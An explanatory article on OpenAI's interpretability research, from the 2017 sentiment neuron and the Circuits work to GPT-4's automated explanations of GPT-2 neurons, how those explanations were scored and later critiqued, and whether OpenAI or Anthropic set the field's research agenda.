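# OpenAI's interpretability research and why it set fewer agendas than Anthropic's

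## What has OpenAI published on interpretability, and what is agenda-setting?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal computations. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, hosted much of the early research in the field and later released methods that many outsiders use. But many people think outside researchers took their research questions mainly from Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff.

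Nobody appears to have studied that opinion systematically. Testing it requires some knowledge of what OpenAI published and a way to distinguish between using a group's tools and working on its questions, since both can be called "influence".

Even the field's name has no settled meaning. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four uses of "mechanistic", from a narrow technical one that requires a claim about causes to a broad cultural one that covers all of interpretability. They also describe a separate community that formed around the word, alongside older research on interpreting language models.

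### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network processes its input in layers of units called neurons. A neuron outputs a number, called its activation, for each token of text (a word or part of one) or, in an image model, for each patch of the picture. These numbers mean little to a human reader on their own. Some researchers hoped that individual neurons would nonetheless have roles that people could understand, and OpenAI found an unusually clear example in 2017.

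In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to those units, with a penalty that favoured using as few as possible, and noticed that one unit carried nearly all the information about whether a review was favourable. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) shows this unit's activation character by character, with large jumps at words such as "best" and "horrendous". On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on the single unit gave 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 together. The researchers could also overwrite the unit's value while the model was writing. Fixing it at 1 produced praise, and fixing it at −1 produced complaints with an occasional kind sentence. That intervention is better evidence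 than the accuracy figure, since it shows that the unit affects what the model writes. But the work gave outsiders a striking example without a programme for studying neurons. The paper was about learning useful representations without labelled data, and the next steps that OpenAI proposed concerned longer documents and broader training text.

The programme came three years later with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, neuron by neuron and connection by connection. All six authors were then at OpenAI. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill, and made three claims that the authors labelled speculative.

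The first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is a concept or property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Technically, the researchers defined it as corresponding to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, which in the simplest case is a single neuron. Their most careful example was a family of curve detectors, neurons that fire for curved edges at a particular angle. They offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For instance, they generated images to make a detector fire as strongly as possible, and got curves. When they rotated a picture, one detector fired less and the next in the family fired more. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and it behaved much like the original.

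They also claimed that features connect through weights to form circuits, small parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable behaviour. In one InceptionV1 circuit, a neuron detects cars by combining earlier features, so that it fires when there are windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues stressed that such claims are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

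Their remaining claim, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Their evidence was limited to curve detectors and one other kind of low-level detector seen in several image networks, and they called it anecdotal. The claim matters because, if it holds, researchers can build a catalogue of features that carries over from model to model. Otherwise they have to start again with each important system.

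Some neurons, unlike the curve detectors, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called these neurons polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

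They proposed superposition to explain where these neurons come from. This is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons. They had seen something like this in the car circuit, where one layer had a clean car detector and the next spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. This saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons: 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs.

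Superposition is one hypothesis about the cause of polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron can have several meanings. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses a small calculation to show that polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next word, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three options the rest of the time, so its average loss (its prediction error) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss and so favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. The forum post *Superposition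 is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways polysemanticity can arise without superposition.

Researchers now dispute what the cat-and-car neuron detects. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread it. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), reported his reasoning that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. On his reading, the inputs only seem unrelated, a possibility that the word "seemingly" in the definition above allows for. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him.

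OpenAI's team next turned to CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. A "Spider-Man" neuron fires for photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero. Neuroscientists had reported similar cells in the human brain in 2005, including one that responded to the actress Halle Berry. Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons and judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet interpretable. The sample was small (the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%), and they did the judging themselves. They also found that because these neurons respond to writing, text in an image can mislead the model. CLIP classified a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod"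 printed over it as an iPod, with 95.5% confidence.

CLIP also showed the limits of reading single neurons. OpenAI's team noted that the model could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but they searched for a San Francisco neuron and never found one. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated shape.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. These units are its latents, and the hope is that each latent corresponds to one feature. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, the list of activations **x** for a given token is approximately

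**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one latent. For any one token almost all of the f's are zero. A passage from a Hebrew contract might come out as a large amount of "legal language", a large amount of "Hebrew text" and very little else. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a version with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron. One of the original neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Most of the latents were far easier to describe.

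### OpenAI's main publications

By the time Anthropic published that result, OpenAI had moved from image models to language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write descriptions of what GPT-2's neurons respond to, and OpenAI released the descriptions, with scores, for every neuron. A year later OpenAI was training its own sparse autoencoders.

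| Date | Publication | Content |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Sentiment neuron, by Radford and colleagues | One unit that tracks the tone of a review |
| March 2020 | *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, first of the Circuits articles | Claims about features, circuits and universality in image networks |
| March 2021 | Multimodal neurons, by Goh and colleagues | Neurons in CLIP that respond to photographs, drawings and words alike |
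| May 2023 | Neuron explanations, by Bills and colleagues | Written explanations of GPT-2's neurons by GPT-4 |
| 2024 | Transformer Debugger | A tool for tracing why a small language model produced a particular output |
| June 2024 | Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 | An autoencoder with 16 million latents |
| 2025 | Persona features | Features tied to the broad misbehaviour that narrow training on bad examples can cause |
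| November 2025 | Weight-sparse transformers | Language models trained with almost all connections at zero, so that their circuits are easier to read |

### Method uptake and agenda-setting influence

In 2020 Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a field without a paradigm. Its researchers did not agree on what the objects of study were, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. A research group can change such a field by supplying methods or by influencing what others study. Method uptake is outsiders' use of a technique, tool, dataset or trained model that a group released. Agenda-setting influence is a group's effect on which questions outsiders study and how they frame them.

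Bricken and colleagues offered the field both a method and an agenda. An appendix to their paper gives advice on training sparse autoencoders, and a researcher who follows it for her own purposes has adopted the method. They also argued that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis and that the task is to find monosemantic features, which have one meaning each. A researcher who looks for these features because Anthropic framed the problem that way has adopted the agenda, even if she writes her own code and never reads the appendix.

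Uptake is easier to document than agenda-setting, because papers name the methods they use, and people who build on released code or a released model usually acknowledge it. Evidence of agenda-setting would be outsiders giving the group's framing as their reason for choosing a question, a topic that was rare before a publication becoming common soon after it, or the group's vocabulary spreading among people who use none of its tools. Criticism counts too, since someone who writes a post arguing that superposition differs from polysemanticity disputes the definitions but accepts that the subject is worth arguing about. Raw citation totals are a poor guide because a citation in a paper's methods section counts the same as one in its opening motivation. Press attention is a worse guide. Fortune (2021) covered the multimodal neurons on the day the article appeared, which is no evidence of what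 other researchers did afterwards.

Projects often mix the two kinds of influence. EleutherAI, an open research group, adapted the OpenAI method of Bills and colleagues to write explanations for the latents of sparse autoencoders. It estimated that its version could label 1.5 million latents in GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. This is clear uptake of OpenAI's method, but the decision to explain latents instead of neurons came from elsewhere. Anthropic's framing is a likely source, though that is an inference. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the image network that OpenAI's team had mapped in 2020, and reports additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the known family. It uses a tool from later work on superposition to pursue a question from OpenAI's Circuits articles.

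Testimony is also evidence, but its weight depends on who gives it. A forum post on *Zoom In* said its claims offered something "upon which you might actually be able to build a field", an early sign of agenda-setting by a team at OpenAI. Cammarata's 2026 essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, refers to the evidence for polysemanticity and superposition "that convinced much of the field, including me". At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues mention other researchers who independently tried sparse autoencoders in response to Anthropic's earlier paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. If that is right, it is close to a model case of agenda-setting, in which one group posed a problem and outsiders tried to solve it. However, this is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and what those outsiders wrote about their reasons would be better evidence.

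Crediting any of this work to a company is awkward because some of the researchers moved. Chris Olah and Shan Carter worked at OpenAI when they co-wrote *Zoom In* and at Anthropic when they co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*. A newcomer looking for features in superposition is using terms that an OpenAI team put forward in 2020, but may well have first seen them in an Anthropic paper. A short history of the field in Astral Codex Ten gives 2023 as the date of the discovery that combinations of neurons represent concepts.

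## How did GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2?

The Circuits articles examined neurons one at a time, largely by looking at what made each one fire. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. That makes 307,200 neurons, too many to examine that way. In May 2023, OpenAI's interpretability team used GPT-4, released two months earlier, to explain them.

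The method explains the neurons of a subject model, in this case GPT-2 XL. An explainer writes a short description of what a neuron responds to, and a simulator uses that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator, but in separate runs, so that the simulator had only the description to work from. If the predictions match the real activations, the description is probably good.

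### Explaining, simulating and scoring

The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they then picked the five excerpts with the highest activations. These figures come from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's released code. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. In both accounts, GPT-4 received only text on which the neuron fired strongly, because the team found that this led to better explanations than random text did.

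GPT-4's prompt lists a text excerpt one token per line, with the neuron's activation next to each token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt also contains a few solved examples from other neurons. GPT-4 then completes a sentence about the neuron. One result, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

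For the simulation, GPT-4 gets this description and another excerpt in the same format, with "unknown" in place of every activation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the team read off the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 at each position and took the weighted average, rather than asking GPT-4 to write out its guesses. If GPT-4 gives a 10% chance to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the simulated activation is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this method produces predictions for a whole excerpt in a single pass through the model, while the obvious approach takes one pass per token.

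The explanation score is the correlation between the simulated activations and the real ones. Write aₜ for the neuron's real activation on token t, sₜ for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages over all the tokens in the scoring text. Then

**score** = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)² ]

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and a score of 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Multiplying all the simulated values by the same positive number does not change the score, so the simulator can use a scale of 0 to 10 even though the neuron does not.

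The scoring text consists of excerpts that the explainer did not receive. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes it as ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Most neurons rarely fire, so a purely random sample might contain no activity at all. If every aₜ is the same, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. The random excerpts are included to penalise vague descriptions, which could score well on top excerpts alone because the simulator would rarely be tested on text where the neuron doesn't fire.

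Suppose a neuron fires on the second word of two-word place names, and the scoring text is five tokens long.

| | to | Hong | Kong | and | back | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "second word of a place name" | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Simulated from "place names" | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

The real activations average 1.8, and those simulated from the good description average 1.6. The numerator is 41.6 and the denominator is √(48.8 × 37.2), or about 42.6, so the good description scores about 0.98. The over-broad description scores 30.8 / √(48.8 × 58.8), or about 0.57. It is badly wrong on only one token, but that token accounts for half of the activity it predicts.

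The penalty for an over-broad description depends on the text. If 95 tokens are added on which the neuron doesn't fire, and the simulator predicts this correctly, the over-broad description's score rises to about 0.70 while the good one's stays at 0.98. EleutherAI later described simulation scoring as biased towards recall, meaning that it rewards a description for covering everything that makes the neuron fire, with only a small penalty for also covering things that don't.

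### The scores

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that, according to GPT-4, they accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The vast majority scored poorly, with an average of 0.147 in layer 10, for example. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 explain ten random neurons from each layer using OpenAI's original prompt and got a similar average of 0.12, though they used the weaker GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

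Most of the highest-scoring neurons are in the early layers, and OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting". A neuron that fires on one particular word is easy to describe without GPT-4. The team therefore compared the explanations with a lookup table, which stores the neuron's average activation for each token and ignores context. If the table predicts a neuron badly, the neuron depends on more than the current word. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, used baselines of this kind to find neurons that respond to similes. Others on the team found a neuron that responds when a pattern breaks and one they named "don't stop".

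The team paid contractors to explain neurons too, and their explanations scored higher on average than GPT-4's. But the gap seems to have been small. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes the same results as putting GPT-4 very close to the average human explanation written from similar data. If so, people's explanations must have scored poorly as well, and GPT-4's ability to write explanations cannot be the main reason for the low scores. Either most neurons have no short description, or the five excerpts do not reveal it, or the simulator fails to use it. The simulator accounts for some of the problem, since its predictions were worse than those people made from the same descriptions.

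The team also varied the size of each model. Larger explainers wrote better explanations, although the improvement was slow, and larger simulators predicted activations better. But Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested that this may be because later layers are harder to explain. The company hoped that explanations would improve along with its models, as part of a wider plan to automate alignment research, but that requires explainers to improve faster than subject models become harder to explain. Most explanations failed in this experiment even though GPT-4, the explainer, was unusually far ahead of GPT-2, the subject.

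### Checking the score itself

GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and used them to predict activations, so an explanation could score well by including cues that help GPT-4 but mean nothing to a human reader. The researchers checked for this by asking people to judge the explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

Another worry is that correlation treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they matter to GPT-2. The team's answer was ablation scoring. They ran GPT-2 with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. For comparison they ran it again with the neuron fixed at its average value, which amounts to having no explanation at all. The measure of change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The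 ablation score is

**ablation score** = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

If the simulated activations shift GPT-2's predictions by 0.002 and the fixed value shifts them by 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. A perfect simulation would score 1, and one no better than the fixed value would score 0. Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard of the paper's two scores, but it takes a lot of compute. The team found that ordinary correlation tracked it reasonably well and used that for most of the work.

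Real neurons have no known correct explanation, so a low score could mean either that the explainer missed a simple pattern or that there was none to find. To separate these cases, the team created 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that a researcher designed by hand to fit a known description. The explainer has to recover that description. Cunningham and colleagues note a weakness seen in the OpenAI work, which is that models sometimes struggle when the pattern depends on the next or previous token rather than the current one. For example, if a neuron fires on whatever comes just before a comma, the explainer could easily describe the words it happened to fire on and miss the comma.

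### Raising the scores

The simplest improvement was to have GPT-4 test its own explanations. Leo Gao, another member of the team, had noticed that they tended to be too broad. In the revision step, GPT-4 proposes text that might be a counterexample, the researchers run it through GPT-2 to see whether the neuron fires, and GPT-4 rewrites the explanation based on the result. For example, if a neuron described as firing on "stop" fires on "don't stop" but not on "bus stop", the explanation is too broad. OpenAI reported that this step raised scores.

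OpenAI also tried changing the model instead of the explanation. It trained models with different activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's total input into its output, and found that this made neurons easier to explain. One of these functions was designed to make activations sparse, so that fewer neurons fire at once. Changing the activation function doesn't help with a model that has already been trained, but developers could use it to make new models easier to explain.

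Gao's search for better directions went furthest from the original idea. It starts from a random direction **w** in a layer, in the hope of ending with one that has a clearer meaning than a polysemantic neuron. On token t the direction has the activation **w** · **x**ₜ, where **x**ₜ is the list of the layer's activations on that token. The search then repeats two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the direction and simulates it, exactly as it would for a neuron.
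2. With the simulated activations sₜ held fixed, the program adjusts **w** to increase the correlation between **w** · **x**ₜ and sₜ.

After the first step fits an explanation to the direction **w**, the second adjusts **w** to fit that explanation better. This is possible because, once the sₜ are fixed, the correlation is a smooth function of **w**, so calculus shows which change to **w** raises it fastest.

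In layer 10, the directions this procedure found scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, that is better than about 98.5% of the neurons. The result fits the view that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses these directions, because the procedure chose them for being easy to explain. A layer's 6,400 neurons can be combined in so many ways that some combinations would match almost any description. A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without using written explanations, so explanation scores can then test them separately.

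### What the team said the method could not do

OpenAI called the explanations "imperfect" in its announcement and listed several limits. A neuron's behaviour may be too complicated for the short descriptions GPT-4 gives. The neuron might be highly polysemantic, or it might respond to a single concept that people have no word for.

The method also describes only what makes a neuron fire, not how its firing affects the rest of the model. OpenAI's example is a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences. The explanation and score would be the same in either case. The team wanted eventually to explain whole circuits of neurons and attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Their 2023 method explained neither attention heads nor the connections between neurons.

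A good score also does not establish why a neuron fires. It measures a correlation on text like GPT-2's training data, and that correlation could break down on unusual text, which is often what matters in safety work. The Decoder also raised the problem of using a stronger model to explain a weaker one. Researchers cannot simply rely on the stronger model's explanations if they do not know whether they can trust it.

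The last limit was cost. Scoring one explanation on 20 excerpts with GPT-4 as the simulator costs about 30 cents, according to the documentation for *neuronpedia scorer*, a small tool that runs OpenAI's scoring code. At that price, scoring one explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a small model, would cost about $92,000.

Along with the explanations, OpenAI released its code, a website for browsing neurons and some further data. According to the repository's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, the release also listed the earlier and later neurons with the strongest connections to each neuron. Outsiders could use those lists to start studying the circuits that the explanations left out. OpenAI added a correction to the documentation in August 2023 because it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of its activation function, which made the published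 activations a little inaccurate. In GPT-2 Small, for which OpenAI had released a separate set of explanations in July, the median error was 0.009 and the 99th percentile was 0.084. OpenAI said that the model behaved very similarly with either version.

### What was new in 2023

For years, researchers had been writing programs to describe neurons, mostly in image models. Network Dissection, a 2017 method by David Bau and colleagues, compared where a neuron fired in a picture with where people had labelled objects, so it could only find concepts on the list of labels. MILAN, published by Hernandez and colleagues in 2022, removed that restriction by writing free-form descriptions. It picks the description that is most likely given the parts of images that activate the neuron, relative to how likely that description is in general. Lee and colleagues point out that many earlier methods for language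 models needed a person to do the work or could detect only simple things such as single tokens.

Automatic description and free-form wording both predate the OpenAI work, but its scale was new. Huang and colleagues called it the largest effort so far to generate explanations of a large language model automatically. The test by simulation was more original. Earlier work had people judge whether a neuron's description was convincing, or compared it with other labels. Simulation uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on every token of a new text, so a program can score it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which applies the test to image models, credits it to the OpenAI team.

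In 2023, Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues took a different approach to testing explanations in a similar problem. Their method, SASC, has a language model summarise the phrases that most activate a unit, then write new text to fit the summary. The score is how much more the unit fires on this text than on unrelated text, in standard deviations. Atkinson and Feucht report that on artificial units with known answers, SASC recovered the right description 88% of the time. Because SASC generates its own test cases, it can check a description against phrases that would almost never appear in ten excerpts. But it gives less information about what the description leaves out, because it doesn't search for other text that makes the unit fire.

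### How later researchers changed the method

Lee and colleagues suspected that a column of tokens and numbers was a poor way to present text to a language model, so they tried showing the excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fired most strongly. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the authors also rated explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and gave the new ones 4.3 out of 5 and the old ones 3.5. With GPT-4 the difference nearly vanished, so for a strong explainer the main gain was the lower price. The website Neuronpedia still offers the original format, under the name *oai_token-act-pair*, with newer models as explainers.

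Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, made larger changes. They kept the explain, simulate and score sequence but had the explainer write many candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one. For one neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The four low-scoring descriptions included "mentions of stability, reliability", while the best one identified word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". With only one attempt, the neuron would probably have seemed impossible to explain.

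Scoring so many candidates with GPT-4 would have been far too expensive, so Choi and colleagues trained a small model with 8 billion parameters only to simulate activations. They also trained an explainer on the winning descriptions. This cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for all 458,752 neurons in the model. The descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for ones that people wrote. The comparison slightly favors the machine, since its descriptions were the best of 25 attempts according to the same kind of score. Still, it suggests that part of the trouble in 2023 came from the explanations rather than the neurons. How large a part is unclear, because the subject model and the text were different too.

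EleutherAI replaced simulation with easier tasks. In its detection test, a language model reads whole passages and says which should activate the unit, rather than putting a number on every token. In its fuzzing test, which Neuronpedia describes under *eleuther_fuzz*, the model sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the unit should fire on them. The passages come from across the unit's range of activations, so weak responses count as well as strong ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes these two tests and three others. One of those, intervention scoring, measures how well an explanation describes what happens to the model's output when researchers change the unit. Intervention scoring directly addresses the full-stop problem, and it identified explanations for some units that the tests based on input text had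 missed.

The explainer can also receive information about the unit's effects from the start. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* prompt, modelled on one of Anthropic's, includes 24 tokens of text around the point of highest activation and the ten output tokens that the unit promotes most. The explainer could then distinguish a full-stop neuron that promotes capitalised words from one that counts sentences.

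Four months after the OpenAI paper, Cunningham and colleagues used the same procedure to explain and score the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. They had trained the autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the early layers, the latents scored well above the other kinds of direction they tried, but in the last layer they scored hardly better. Scores varied a good deal between latents. The first five in one layer got 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 had described the one that scored −0.11 as responding to "actions performed by a subject or object", but the negative score means that the latent tended to fire slightly less where the simulator expected more.

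In 2023, OpenAI said it wanted models to form hypotheses about a network, test them and revise them, as a researcher would. MAIA, a 2024 system from a team that included Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann, comes closer to this for image models. It gives a language model tools for generating and editing pictures. To check whether a neuron responds to a dog or to the grass behind it, MAIA can remove the grass and measure the activation again. Atkinson and Feucht report that, on artificial neurons whose behaviour was already known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to human-written ones. For language models, *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to split a polysemantic neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and revise the description of each against the real activations. On three openly available models,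 its explanations got higher correlation scores than single-pass explanations.

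## Were the neurons as hard to explain as the 2023 scores suggested?

A neuron can get a low explanation score for two reasons. It may have no short description, for instance because of superposition. Neurons would then be poor units of analysis, and a better explainer would not help much. Or the neuron may have a good description that GPT-4 failed to find in five excerpts, or that the simulator failed to turn into accurate activation predictions. Low scores would then reflect the limits of the 2023 tools more than the properties of GPT-2.

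Leo Gao searched for directions that were easier to explain than neurons, and the ones he found scored far above the neurons in the same layer. This supports the view that neurons are poor units of analysis. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites the low neuron scores as evidence for the same view, and adds that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic models has found polysemantic ones. OpenAI was more hopeful that the tools could improve, since revising explanations and using larger explainer models had raised the scores. But changing the activation function had raised them too, which suggests that the neurons themselves differ in how easy they are to explain.

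### Testing the best explanations

In September 2023, Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations that had scored well, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. They read each one as a strict claim that the neuron fires on every string that fits the description and on nothing else.

To test the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. For the second half, they searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether those passages fit. They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and threw out the rest.

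On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the strings on which the neuron fired. F1, the usual measure combining the two, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information, but they were far from reliable. For example, the neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on a Wednesday but not on a Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Explanations with higher scores were not more accurate within this group, where the correlation between score and F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 explanations were among the highest-scoring, so this result does not show that the score is useless over its full range.

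Huang and colleagues also worked out how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000" and "2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the scoring text. The five excerpts with top activations were chosen because they contain "2000". If one random excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of finding it in at least one of the five random excerpts is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

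Their test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring explanations accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. If a neuron also responds faintly to unrelated text, its explanation's recall in this test falls a lot, but its explanation score hardly changes.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their explanations imply. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents years, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built tasks like this around numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27% of all the explanations. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer as expected.

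They then swapped groups of neurons, choosing those whose explanations best matched the concept. On most tasks this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, though it worked somewhat better for number neurons. A much simpler method, choosing the neurons whose activity most closely tracked the relevant words, worked much better than using GPT-4's explanations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this simpler way accounted for 80% of the effect.

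These results give some support to both readings of the low scores. The failure of single neurons is evidence against treating them as units, although a layer with many number neurons might make up for the loss of one. But the relevant neurons did exist, and GPT-4's explanations did not identify them. The vagueness of English may be part of the problem. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and a description such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues concluded that researchers should study groups of neurons, and might do better to describe them in something like a programming language.

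### Cammarata's case against the tools

Nick Cammarata, a member of the 2023 team, made the strongest defence of neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. OpenAI's list of contributions credits Cammarata with the initial idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons. The essay's working hypothesis is that most neurons have one main job, and that poor tools and flaws in early networks hid this.

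Cammarata's best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron, which he now thinks detects pointed V shapes. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard reading, that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". Any two pictures have something in common, so the neuron's response to other things is better evidence. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The description "cats and cars" would not predict the response to pool tables. HeadTopics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with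 the V shape as their common feature.

He calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends to things close to what it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron was polysemantic. Superposition involves no such chain of related meanings.

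Cammarata also takes back *Zoom In*'s interpretation of the car circuit as superposition. He says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the dog neurons and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

InceptionV1's last layer had been another reason for pessimism, because the team found almost no interpretable neurons in it. Cammarata blames the architecture. He judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret when the network has later design improvements but the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Those neurons were no harder to interpret, which suggests that a shortage of neurons wasn't the cause of the problem.

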